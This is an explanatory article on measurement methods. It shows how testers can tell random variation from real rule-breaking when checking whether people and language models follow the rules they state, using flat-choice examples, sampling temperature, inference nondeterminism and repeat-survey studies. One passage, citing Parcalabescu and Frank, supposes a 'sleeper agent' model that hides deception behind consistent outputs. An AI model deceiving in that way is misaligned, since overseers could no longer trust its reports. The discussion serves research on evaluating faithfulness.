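# Separating noise from unfaithfulness when testing whether people and language models follow their stated rules

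## Why random variation can look like a broken rule

A faithfulness test compares the rule a person gives for their decisions with the decisions they make. Psychologists have run such tests on people since at least the 1970s. Computer scientists now run them on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to find out whether a model's account of its own behaviour is reliable. Both people and models sometimes give different answers when asked the same thing twice, so some of what looks like rule-breaking is ordinary variation. Because people and models vary by different amounts, comparing their raw scores can mislead.

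### The basic experiment

Suppose a respondent chooses between pairs of flats, each with a monthly rent and a commuting time. When asked how it decides, the respondent says it takes the cheaper flat unless that flat's commute exceeds 45 minutes. This is its *stated rule*, the rule, policy or set of attribute weights that a respondent says governs its answers. The tester works out what the rule predicts for every pair. If one flat costs $900 with a 40-minute commute and the other costs $1,050 with a 20-minute commute, the rule predicts the respondent will choose the first. If the cheaper flat's commute were 50 minutes, the rule would predict the second. When both commutes exceed 45 minutes, the rule gives no clear prediction, and a careful tester drops the pair.

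The *faithfulness rate* is the share of answers that match the predictions. The *apparent violation rate*, or V, is the remaining share, the answers that conflict with the stated rule for any reason. A *respondent* is one person, or one model under fixed settings, so ten samples from the same model count as ten repeats by one respondent.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, ran a version of this experiment on safety policies. Mittal asked four models what they would refuse in each of 45 categories of harmful request, used each stated policy to predict whether the model would refuse or comply on each test item, and counted how often the model's answers matched the predictions. The share of matching answers, averaged over categories, ranged from about 0.25 for the least faithful model to 0.80 for the most faithful.

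Other experimenters ask for weights instead of a yes-or-no rule. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices, each between two homes that differed on nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these *stated weights* with *revealed weights*, which they estimated by fitting a statistical model to the choices. For the average participant, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 in one home-rental study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when the choices were between films.

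Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran the corresponding experiment on language models. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented agents with random preferences, so that the models could not infer the weights from common sense, and then asked the models to report those weights. Stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, and at about 0.75 after further training on accurate reports. The difference between 0.80 for people and 0.54 for GPT-4o does not establish that people know themselves better. The experiments differed in design, and noise in either the stated or the revealed weights lowers the correlation, an effect that may have been larger in one experiment than in the other.

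### Where the question comes from

The modern argument over self-reported reasons starts with Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known demonstration, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often rely on a plausible theory of what causes such choices instead of observing their own reasoning. Their reports are accurate when that theory happens to be correct.

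The two psychologists acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would sway people were no better than the participants' reports.

Random slips cannot explain the stockings result, because slips among identical pairs would spread evenly over the four positions. But this protection comes from comparing group totals, which do not show which shoppers the position had swayed. The same problem arose in another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, in which 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", meant to nudge them towards "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson had to estimate the number of influenced students by subtracting the uncued group's results. The number who reported an influence,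 divided by that estimate, ranged from 0 to 244% over eight target words. The newer experiments score each respondent's answers against that respondent's own rule, which gives a verdict on each individual but also allows random slips to affect it.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) state the problem for language models most directly in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Many faithfulness tests alter a model's input and check whether the output changes. These tests rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Yet one model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt on two runs. Taken literally, the assumption implies that the model used two reasoning processes. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that testers should not treat a single run's output as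 definitive evidence of faithfulness. Their opinion paper includes no experiment and no procedure for correcting for this variation.

### Four causes of a mismatch

When an answer conflicts with the stated rule, any of four things may have happened, and they do not all count against the rule.

**Random response error** occurs when the respondent means to give one answer and gives the other. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists a lapse of attention, a misread description and pressing the wrong button as typical causes in people. *Noise in Cognition* calls this response noise, variability that enters after the important mental work is over. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the random draw of each token (a word or piece of a word), which the temperature setting makes more or less variable. In both cases, we can picture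 an underlying answer, which the respondent would give without noise, and a recorded answer, which usually matches it. The *error rate*, e, is the probability that noise turns the underlying answer into the other one.

If a respondent's underlying answers follow the rule on all 100 items and the error rate is 5%, the tester will record about five violations, all caused by noise. Noise can also hide real violations. The *true violation share*, p, is the share of items on which the underlying answer conflicts with the stated rule. If p is 20% and the error rate is 10%, then on 100 items noise makes about 8 of the 80 rule-following answers look like violations and about 2 of the 20 real violations look like rule-following answers. The tester sees V = 26%. Noise adds more violations than it hides in this case because more of the underlying answers follow the rule than conflict with it.

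Researchers studying gambling choices faced this problem well before anyone tested language models. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) discusses an earlier experiment in which 124 undergraduates each chose twice between a safer and a riskier gamble. Within each problem, both gambles included the same 80% chance of the same prize, $2 in one problem and $100 in the other. Several theories of choice, including expected utility, imply that this shared part should make no difference. Yet 32 students switched from safe to risky, and 13 switched the other way. Those 13 might follow a different theory. They might equally have preferred the same type of gamble, safe or risky, in both problems and made one mistake. Presenting each problem only once cannot show which explanation is correct.

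People can also break a stated rule because they have changed their minds. Birnbaum and Bahra assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of trials, so that only error can cause a reversal there, but may change between blocks. Someone might state the 45-minute rule on Monday, spend the week on a bad train line, and choose on Friday with a 30-minute limit in mind. Friday's choices will repeatedly break Monday's rule in a clear pattern, even though the rule was accurate when the person stated it. A model with fixed weights does not drift like this by itself, but its provider can replace the version behind a product name, and the new version is, strictly speaking, a new respondent.

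Herrewijnen and colleagues treat sensitivity to irrelevant wording separately from run-to-run variation, and point to evidence that spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, even a missing comma, can alter a model's answer. Repeating the identical prompt will not expose this problem, since a model may answer one wording the same way every time and a trivially different wording the other way every time. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a change of framing also shifted models' descriptions of their own internal state, while the functional state stayed fixed. A tester who collects a model's stated rule under one framing might therefore have collected a different rule under another.

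The stated rule may not describe the respondent's behaviour, which is what a faithfulness test is meant to detect. For example, the respondent may say its limit is 45 minutes but actually use a limit of 35. Violations will then cluster in the pairs where the cheaper flat is between 35 and 45 minutes away, and they will recur when the tester repeats those pairs.

Whether wording effects count as noise or as unfaithfulness depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know whether rent and commute matter in the way the respondent claims can treat the effect of a comma as noise and average it out. But if the tester wants to know whether the respondent has named what drives its answers, a comma that flips the choice is a cause the rule left out, much as the shoppers left out position.

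Researchers can also attribute too much to noise. Economists often fit choices with a model of preferences plus a parameter for random scatter around them. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) uses portfolio choices from four studies to show that the scatter parameter absorbs systematic behaviour that the assumed preferences cannot express. Testing stated rules in the same way would excuse a false rule by counting its failures as random error. Estimating noise from repeated answers to the same question is safer than estimating it from the answers that don't fit the rule.

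Testers can err in the opposite direction by assuming the wrong kind of rule. Morris and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. When they fitted their own models, they found that only 40% of participants did this; the rest used shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute. If a tester assumes the full weighing, a person who accurately reports using a shortcut will look inaccurate.

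### What answers alone can show

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that even a perfect score, with every slip removed, would not show that a language model's explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation is usually defined as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and the existing tests do not examine that process. One test inserts words into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. Another plants a mistake in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. Both tests only compare the model's outputs with each other. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, or it could be a "sleeper agent" that hides its deception behind consistent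 outputs. Agreement between outputs is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Parcalabescu and Frank call this agreement self-consistency. For measuring noise the word needs a narrower sense: *self-consistency* is how often a respondent gives the same answer to the same item. (A decoding method of the same name, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers, is something else again.)

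Parcalabescu and Frank support their argument by comparing existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. For a single model on a single dataset, the share of examples that passed as faithful ranged from 1% on one test to 65% on another, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property. Part of the spread may be noise. When they ran the tests three times on a subset of models, the existing tests had large standard deviations because the models generated different explanations on each run. With 100 examples per test, noise probably can't explain a 64-point gap, but smaller gaps may mean very little.

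Noise also complicates the claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank observe that passing a consistency test is only provisional, since the next input might reveal a contradiction. When answers vary at random, failing on one item is provisional too, because a person or model that describes its own rule accurately will still sometimes give an answer that doesn't match it.

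We can still test whether a stated rule predicts behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They test this by comparing an observer's predictions with and without the explanation. A letting agent who knows that a client's stated rule predicts nine in ten of the client's choices has learned something useful, wherever the rule comes from.

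Successful prediction does not establish self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact test items and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at 0.24 on average. The models did about as well, at 0.28, when asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how high a perfect predictor could have scored given the noise in the measured behaviour. They note that without this estimate, a low correlation could mean either that the prediction carries no signal or that there was nothing measurable to predict.

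### People and a model choosing flats

A tester gives the flat-hunting task to a group of people and to one language model. All state the same rule, which is to choose the cheaper flat unless the commute exceeds 45 minutes. Each respondent sees every pair twice, in the same words and within one session, so changes of mind or wording should have little effect. The tester records V and the *disagreement rate*, D, which is the share of items on which a respondent's two answers differ.

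| | Apparent violation rate (V) | Disagreement rate (D) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 18% |
| Model | 12% | 2% |

The model does better than the people by six points on V, but that alone doesn't show that it follows its stated rule more faithfully. The people contradict themselves on almost one pair in five, and no fixed rule could match both of their answers on those pairs. The model hardly ever contradicts itself, so few of its violations can be slips. The tester can't correct for slips by subtracting D from V, because a disagreement may come from a slip in either of the two answers.

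## Where variability comes from in people and in language models

The people choosing flats contradicted themselves far more often than the model did, and their inconsistency has different causes. A person's inconsistency arises as they take in the options, weigh them and press a button, and a tester has little control over it. Much of a model's inconsistency comes from random sampling, and the tester or the company serving the model can set how random that sampling is.

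### Noise in people

Some noise enters through the senses. The number of photons reaching the eye from a steady light varies at random, and the nervous system adds more variation. This noise matters much more when someone judges which of two faint patches is brighter than when they read rents and commuting times. According to *Noise in Cognition*, sensory noise is close to zero when the options appear as numerals, apart from occasional lapses of attention.

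Noise also arises while a person works out which option is better. In one experiment reviewed there, people combined several visual cues to decide on a category. The experimenters repeated identical trials to separate random mistakes from fixed ones, which recur each time. Randomness in the reasoning accounted for two thirds of the noise.

Slips at the moment of response, such as pressing the wrong key, seem to contribute less. We can roughly estimate how often they happen from choices in which one gamble is plainly better, such as a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 against a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. When people saw such a pair twice, they reversed their choice 2.4% of the time in one study and 5.5% in another. When the gambles had similar expected values, they reversed about 25% of the time. People are as likely to press the wrong key in either case, so slips can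 explain only a few of those 25 percentage points.

People's answers also drift over time. When people choose repeatedly between gambles, they tend to shift towards the safer ones. Even after researchers allowed for this trend, more than 14% of repeated choices remained inconsistent. In tasks such as tapping out a three-second interval, errors resemble earlier errors, sometimes from many trials before. Two answers given a minute apart may therefore share a passing inclination that two answers a week apart would not, so separating drift from noise requires repeating the question at more than one interval.

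### Why errors cluster near a tie

The gambling results fit a simple explanation. Suppose a renter follows the 45-minute rule faithfully, but their sense of the limit varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. Under the rule, the renter should reject a cheaper flat that is 47 minutes away, but they will accept it whenever their sense of the limit exceeds 47 minutes, which happens 31% of the time. They will accept a flat 53 minutes away 2% of the time, and one 60 minutes away almost never.

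A single error rate for this renter would be an average over the pairs the tester chose, so it would depend on that choice. A faithful renter would look unreliable on a test full of commutes between 43 and 47 minutes, while almost anyone would look consistent if the commutes were all 10 or 80 minutes. People and models therefore need to answer the same items before their error rates can be compared.

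### The random draw in a model

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software then draws a token at random according to them, a process that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. The formula is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. If only two answers are in play and their logits differ by g, the less likely one appears with probability

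1 / (1 + exp(g / T)).

With a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, this is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12%. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps and temperatures.

| Logit gap | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap. The top row shows that models, like people, are least consistent when two answers are nearly tied.

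In this simple case the model's underlying answer is the one with the higher logit, and the error rate e is the figure in the table. If the rule's answer had a logit 2 higher than the alternative on every pair of flats, the model's apparent violation rate would be 2%, 12% or 27%, depending only on the temperature. A tester cannot vary a person's error rate in this way. Distraction makes people's choices more erratic, but it may also change how they decide, whereas temperature leaves the model's logits for a given prompt unchanged.

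### Models that reason before answering

The calculation works when the model's whole response is one token, such as "A" or "B". Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and the software samples every token of that reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the model's thinking is always on and that an "effort" setting controls its depth.

Suppose a model is choosing between two flats, and it begins its reasoning with the rent 70% of the time and the commute 30% of the time. When it begins with the rent, it picks the cheaper flat with 99% probability. When it begins with the commute, it picks the more expensive one with 99% probability. Overall, it picks the more expensive flat in 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 99%, or about 30%, of its answers. A tester who looked only at the final token's probability would see 99% and estimate an error rate of 1%.

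Lowering the temperature also reduces errors less than the one-token formula suggests. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of an unlikely final token falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that the reasoning opens with the commute falls only from 30% to about 16%, and the share of answers choosing the more expensive flat falls with it. A real chain of reasoning can contain thousands of tokens and many points where it could go more than one way, so no short formula links temperature to the error rate, and the tester has to measure that rate by repeating the question.

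When a model reasons before answering, its underlying answer is harder to define. Suppose its reasoning can begin in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the first leads to the cheaper flat. Always taking the most likely token would then give the cheaper flat, although 60% of sampled answers would be the more expensive one. For such models, it makes more sense to treat the answer that most samples reach as the underlying one.

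### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

At a temperature of 0, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but it often doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

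Some of the variability in language models comes from how computers round numbers. Computers store each number to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can shift the logits slightly.

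The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software's method of adding depends on the batch's size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't see how many other people are sending requests, so to the user the output varies unpredictably with traffic. When the researchers replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest of these versions took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

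This account corrects a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave that explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, but their measurements don't depend on it. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one maths benchmark, a reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90% of the problems with the commonly used 16-bit number format BF16, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

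Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same answer. On that benchmark, the reasoning model's accuracy varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. On a harder test of 30 problems, its standard deviation was 9 points, compared with under 2 for each of the two non-reasoning models, though one changed answer on that test moves the score by more than 3 points. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so these figures don't give the disagreement rate that a faithfulness test needs.

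*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often language models acting as judges reversed a verdict when asked again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still flipped on 7 of the 29 questions at temperature 0, including one on which it flipped half the time. A tester who assumed that temperature 0 had removed the noise would count some of those flips as broken rules.

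Rounding differences also matter mostly when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model over 32,640 token choices, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all with a gap of less than 0.05 between the top two logits. Only 4.3% of all choices were that close. Rerunning the sequences one at a time changed no choices.

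Even flips this rare add up over a long answer. In a version of the model fine-tuned on school maths problems and run at lower precision, batching changed 197 of about 30,000 tokens, or 0.66%. The answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips were independent, about 54% of answers would contain at least one, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% diverged. They also found that the effect could disappear by accident. At a sequence length of 512 tokens, one model showed no batch effect at any batch size they tried, while at 256 tokens batching disturbed more than half of the steps. Checking repeatability at only one prompt length may therefore miss the effect.

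Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not solve this problem either, because the seed controls the draws but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

### When the tester cannot set the temperature

Experimenters have lost some control over models' noise as reasoning models have spread. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5-mini, used temperature 0 for Gemini but could not set a temperature for GPT-5-mini, so it did not try to compare their randomness.

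In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), models graded the same 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1, which allows a temperature of 0, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, whose minimum temperature was 1, did so for 13.0%. The models differ in more than temperature, so we can't attribute the whole gap to sampling.

Users can still adjust reasoning effort on many of these models, but it is not a substitute for temperature. It changes how much the model reasons before answering, which may change the answer it reaches.

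### A test with temperatures matched to people

If temperature controls a model's noise, a tester might try raising the temperature until the model's answers vary as much as people's do. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tried this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, a study of how people and models apply rules, using human answers collected by January 2025.

Nunes and colleagues gave 115 people short stories about rules and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone had broken the rule. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance. A blind customer with a calm guide dog breaks only the rule's wording, while a customer with a badly behaved monkey breaks only its purpose. Each person rated 16 stories, which covered four rules and every combination of wording and purpose broken or kept. The researchers also ran 240 separate instances each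 of Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

To choose the temperatures, they calculated the standard deviation of the human ratings for each story in a previously published set. They then tried ten temperatures per model, with ten responses at each, and kept the one whose spread was closest to the human pattern. The best settings were 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.9 for Gemini Pro, 1.0 for Llama and 1.8 for GPT-4o. Evidently a temperature of 1 produces different amounts of noise in different models.

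The models still varied less than the people. The average standard deviation was 1.16 points for people, 0.70 for both Llama and Gemini Pro, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Only Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o differed significantly from people. Some models gave certain stories the same rating every time. In a follow-up, four newer models also varied less than people. Two of them offered no suitable temperature control, so Nunes and colleagues matched them by adjusting reasoning effort instead.

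The human figure measures how much 115 people differed from one another, because nobody rated the same story twice. It combines each person's own noise with lasting disagreements about what counts as breaking a rule. The model figure comes from repeated ratings by a single model, so these results don't show that models are more self-consistent than people. If lasting disagreement made up three quarters of the human variance, the standard deviation of one person's repeated ratings would be √(0.25 × 1.16²), or 0.58, about the same as Claude 3 Opus's. We can't tell from this study whether the true share is higher or lower.

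A later experiment in the same study shows why adjusting effort is a poor way to control noise. Nunes and colleagues found that changing the effort level made no detectable difference to the ratings for most of the reasoning models they tried. But GPT-OSS, an open model, was more inclined to rate a case as a violation at low effort than at medium or high, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to a rule's wording as effort rose. A tester who adjusted effort in those two models to match human variability would also have changed the judgments being tested.

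### Choosing the settings

For a test meant to show how a model behaves in use, the natural choice is the settings its users get. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) kept both models at a temperature of 1.0 to reflect the ordinary consumer's experience and sent each prompt 30 times. Someone relying on a chatbot's account of how it picks flats will see its random answers as well as its underlying ones, and the tester needs enough repeats to tell the two apart.

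Temperature 0 needs fewer runs, and for one-token answers it comes close to recording the underlying answer directly. That makes it useful for finding real violations, but it makes a raw comparison with people unfair, because their scores still contain all their noise. It also hides how weakly a model favours an answer. Suppose the logits favour the rule-breaking answer by only 0.2. At temperature 1 the model breaks the rule on 55% of repeats, so the tester can see that the two answers are nearly tied. At temperature 0 it breaks the rule almost every time, which looks like a firm policy. A model that reasons first follows just one chain of reasoning at temperature 0, and that chain may not lead to its usual answer.

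Matching the model's variance to human variance is reasonable when the aim is to imitate a population of survey respondents, as long as the tester remembers that human variance includes disagreement between people. A faithfulness test would instead have to match how often one person contradicts themselves on the same items. Even if the average rates matched perfectly, the model and the person could be inconsistent on different pairs of flats. High temperatures can also damage the answers. GPT-4o, which Nunes and colleagues set to a temperature of 1.8, lost 1,056 of its 3,840 ratings, mostly because it failed an attention check, though they did not test whether the temperature caused this.

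For most comparisons, it is better to sample repeatedly at the deployment settings and add a second run at temperature 0 where the provider allows it. Yuan and colleagues also recommend several sampled runs with error bars, or 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who must rely on a single greedy run. Most users of a commercial service cannot choose its arithmetic, but they can record the exact model version, temperature, effort level and dates of the runs. They should also check that the service applies the settings they send, since Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature setting that has no effect.

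## Measuring how consistent each group is with itself

To find out how often respondents change their answers, a tester has to ask them the same questions again. This is harder with people, who may remember their earlier answers, than with a model, because the tester can start a new conversation with the model each time.

### Repeating questions to people

Political scientists can do this with one extra question in conjoint surveys, where people choose between two options that differ on several attributes, much like the pairs of flats. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published surveys on subjects such as housing developments, immigration and climate agreements. Each respondent made five choices and then faced the first one again, with the left and right options swapped. People picked the same option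 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the survey, so their disagreement rate was 19% to 27%.

None of the 9,472 people in the researchers' surveys reported noticing a repeat. Descriptions with many attributes are probably hard to memorise, and swapping the sides makes a pair harder to recognise. Swapping also stops someone who always clicks on the left from looking consistent. People are more likely to remember their answers to simpler questions, and can often recall their answer to an ordinary survey question 20 minutes later. A tester should put several other pairs between the repeats and avoid repeating anything striking, such as a flat with an absurdly low rent.

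One repeated pair per person is enough to estimate a group's average consistency, but judging individuals takes more repeats. The repeated pairs should be a random sample of the test's pairs, since errors may be more common when the two options are nearly tied.

Clayton and colleagues found little sign of such clustering. They measured agreement on 48 pairs of news articles in two separate samples, and the pairs with more agreement in one sample didn't reliably have more in the other (the correlation was 0.23, which could be due to chance). But a near-tie for one reader may be an easy choice for another, and averaging over readers can hide this. Agreement was often lower among younger, non-white and male respondents, so the people who answer the repeats should resemble those who take the faithfulness test, and ideally be the same people.

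Consistency also depends on the form of the question. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after about a week, people made the same conjoint choice 79.5% of the time, but gave the same answer to direct questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time. A person's stated rule might likewise be steadier than their choices, so a tester can't infer one's consistency from the other's.

Because preferences can change over time, the best design repeats some pairs within the session and again days later. If disagreement is 12% within a session and 20% across a week, the extra eight percentage points suggest that some people's preferences changed.

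Testers whose data has no repeated questions can still roughly estimate consistency. Clayton and colleagues compared each respondent's answers to different questions, plotted agreement against the number of attributes on which the questions differed, and extended the line to zero differences. The result was close to the directly measured figure in all eight surveys. However, the method assumes the line stays straight beyond the data.

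### Repeating prompts to models

Each repeat with a model should start in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply copy them. The tester should also keep the model version, temperature and effort level fixed, which is difficult in a consumer chat product. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of metaphors from two sessions. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 through the API, the connection that programs use, but at only 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT interface.

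If the random seed is fixed as well, the repeats may only be copies, because some software always produces the same text from the same prompt and seed. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues avoided this by giving each repeat its own seed. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), some models produced byte-identical outputs across 40 repeats, giving a correlation of 1.00. The paper calls this code-stability. It shows that the software is repeatable, but not that the model would give the same answer to an equivalent question.

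The tester should record the order of the options, because it can change a model's answer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the answer options on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Llama 3.1 8B answered consistently on only 28% of one racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% of one sexism questionnaire. Both are small, older models, and newer ones may do better. Repeating questions in the same order can miss this problem. A model that always picks the first flat listed would have a disagreement rate of 0% if the order stayed fixed and 100% if the tester swapped it. The tester should run some repeats in the same order and some with the order swapped, and report the two rates separately. The swapped rate is the one to compare with results from people who saw the sides swapped.

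How many samples to take depends on what the tester wants to know. With two answers to each of 100 items, a tester can estimate a disagreement rate of 10% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Adding items usually improves this estimate more than adding repeats. Finding out which items are unstable takes many more repeats. If a model gives its less common answer to an item 10% of the time, three samples will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and the item will look stable. With 20 samples, the chance of missing the variation falls to 12%.

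### Agreement and kappa for yes-or-no answers

The simplest measure for two-option answers is *percent agreement*, the share of items that a respondent answers the same way twice. It equals 1 − D. Some of this agreement would occur even if the two sets of answers had nothing to do with each other, and *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the respondent chooses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

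Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 pairs of flats twice. Each changes their answer on six pairs, switching to the cheaper flat in three and to the more expensive one in the other three. But Ana, unlike Ben, nearly always chooses the cheaper flat.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper flat both times | 92 | 47 |
| More expensive flat both times | 2 | 47 |
| Changed answer | 6 | 6 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
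| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Ana chooses the cheaper flat 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Her kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37, which many researchers would call poor, even though she changes her mind 6% of the time, the same as Ben.

Kappa also depends on how the tester labels the answers. Suppose the tester records Ana's choices as "flat 1" or "flat 2" instead, and the cheaper flat is flat 1 half the time. Chance agreement drops to 50% and her kappa rises to 0.88, although her answers are the same.

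Percent agreement is better than kappa for correcting violation rates, because it counts changed answers directly and the tester can turn it into an error rate. Kappa measures how reliably the repeats show which items a respondent departs from its usual answer on. Ana's repeats don't show this reliably, because she chose the more expensive flat both times on only two pairs and just once on six others.

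### Five sessions of choosing kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more thorough repeat studies on people. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and drinking habits. Participants did up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients' sides randomised each time.

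On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how close each comparison was to a tie for each participant, and found that answers were less stable closer to a tie. This supports the view that errors cluster near ties and shows why the analysis has to use each person's own preferences.

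These percentages measure how often someone departs from their usual answer, which is different from how often two of their answers disagree. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers disagree, which is 36%. The percentage of departures also depends on the number of repeats. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would depart from their usual answer 34% of the time on average over six answers, and 38% over ten. The expected disagreement rate between pairs would be 50% in both cases. When people and models have different numbers of repeats, a tester should therefore compare disagreement between pairs of answers.

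Dropout may have made the participants look more consistent than everyone who signed up. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and only 404 of those completed at least three sessions and entered the analysis. Suppose half of a group disagree with themselves on 10% of items and the other half on 30%, for an average of 20%. If 80% of the consistent people return but only 40% of the inconsistent ones do, the average among those who return is 16.7%, even though nobody has become more consistent. Excluding people who fail attention checks can have the same effect. A tester can check for the effect of dropout by repeating some items within the first session and comparing the people who later left with those who stayed.

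To tell changed preferences from noise, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then used each pair of a person's models to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons and scored the models' agreement with a formula like kappa. If a person's answers vary but the fitted model stays the same, the person is probably applying one policy noisily, whereas if the model also changes, the policy may have changed.

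The researchers divided the participants at the median on both measures. They classed 147 people as stable in both answers and fitted models, and 153 as unstable in both. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and 49 had the reverse. Agreement between session models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), as we would expect if some preferences were drifting.

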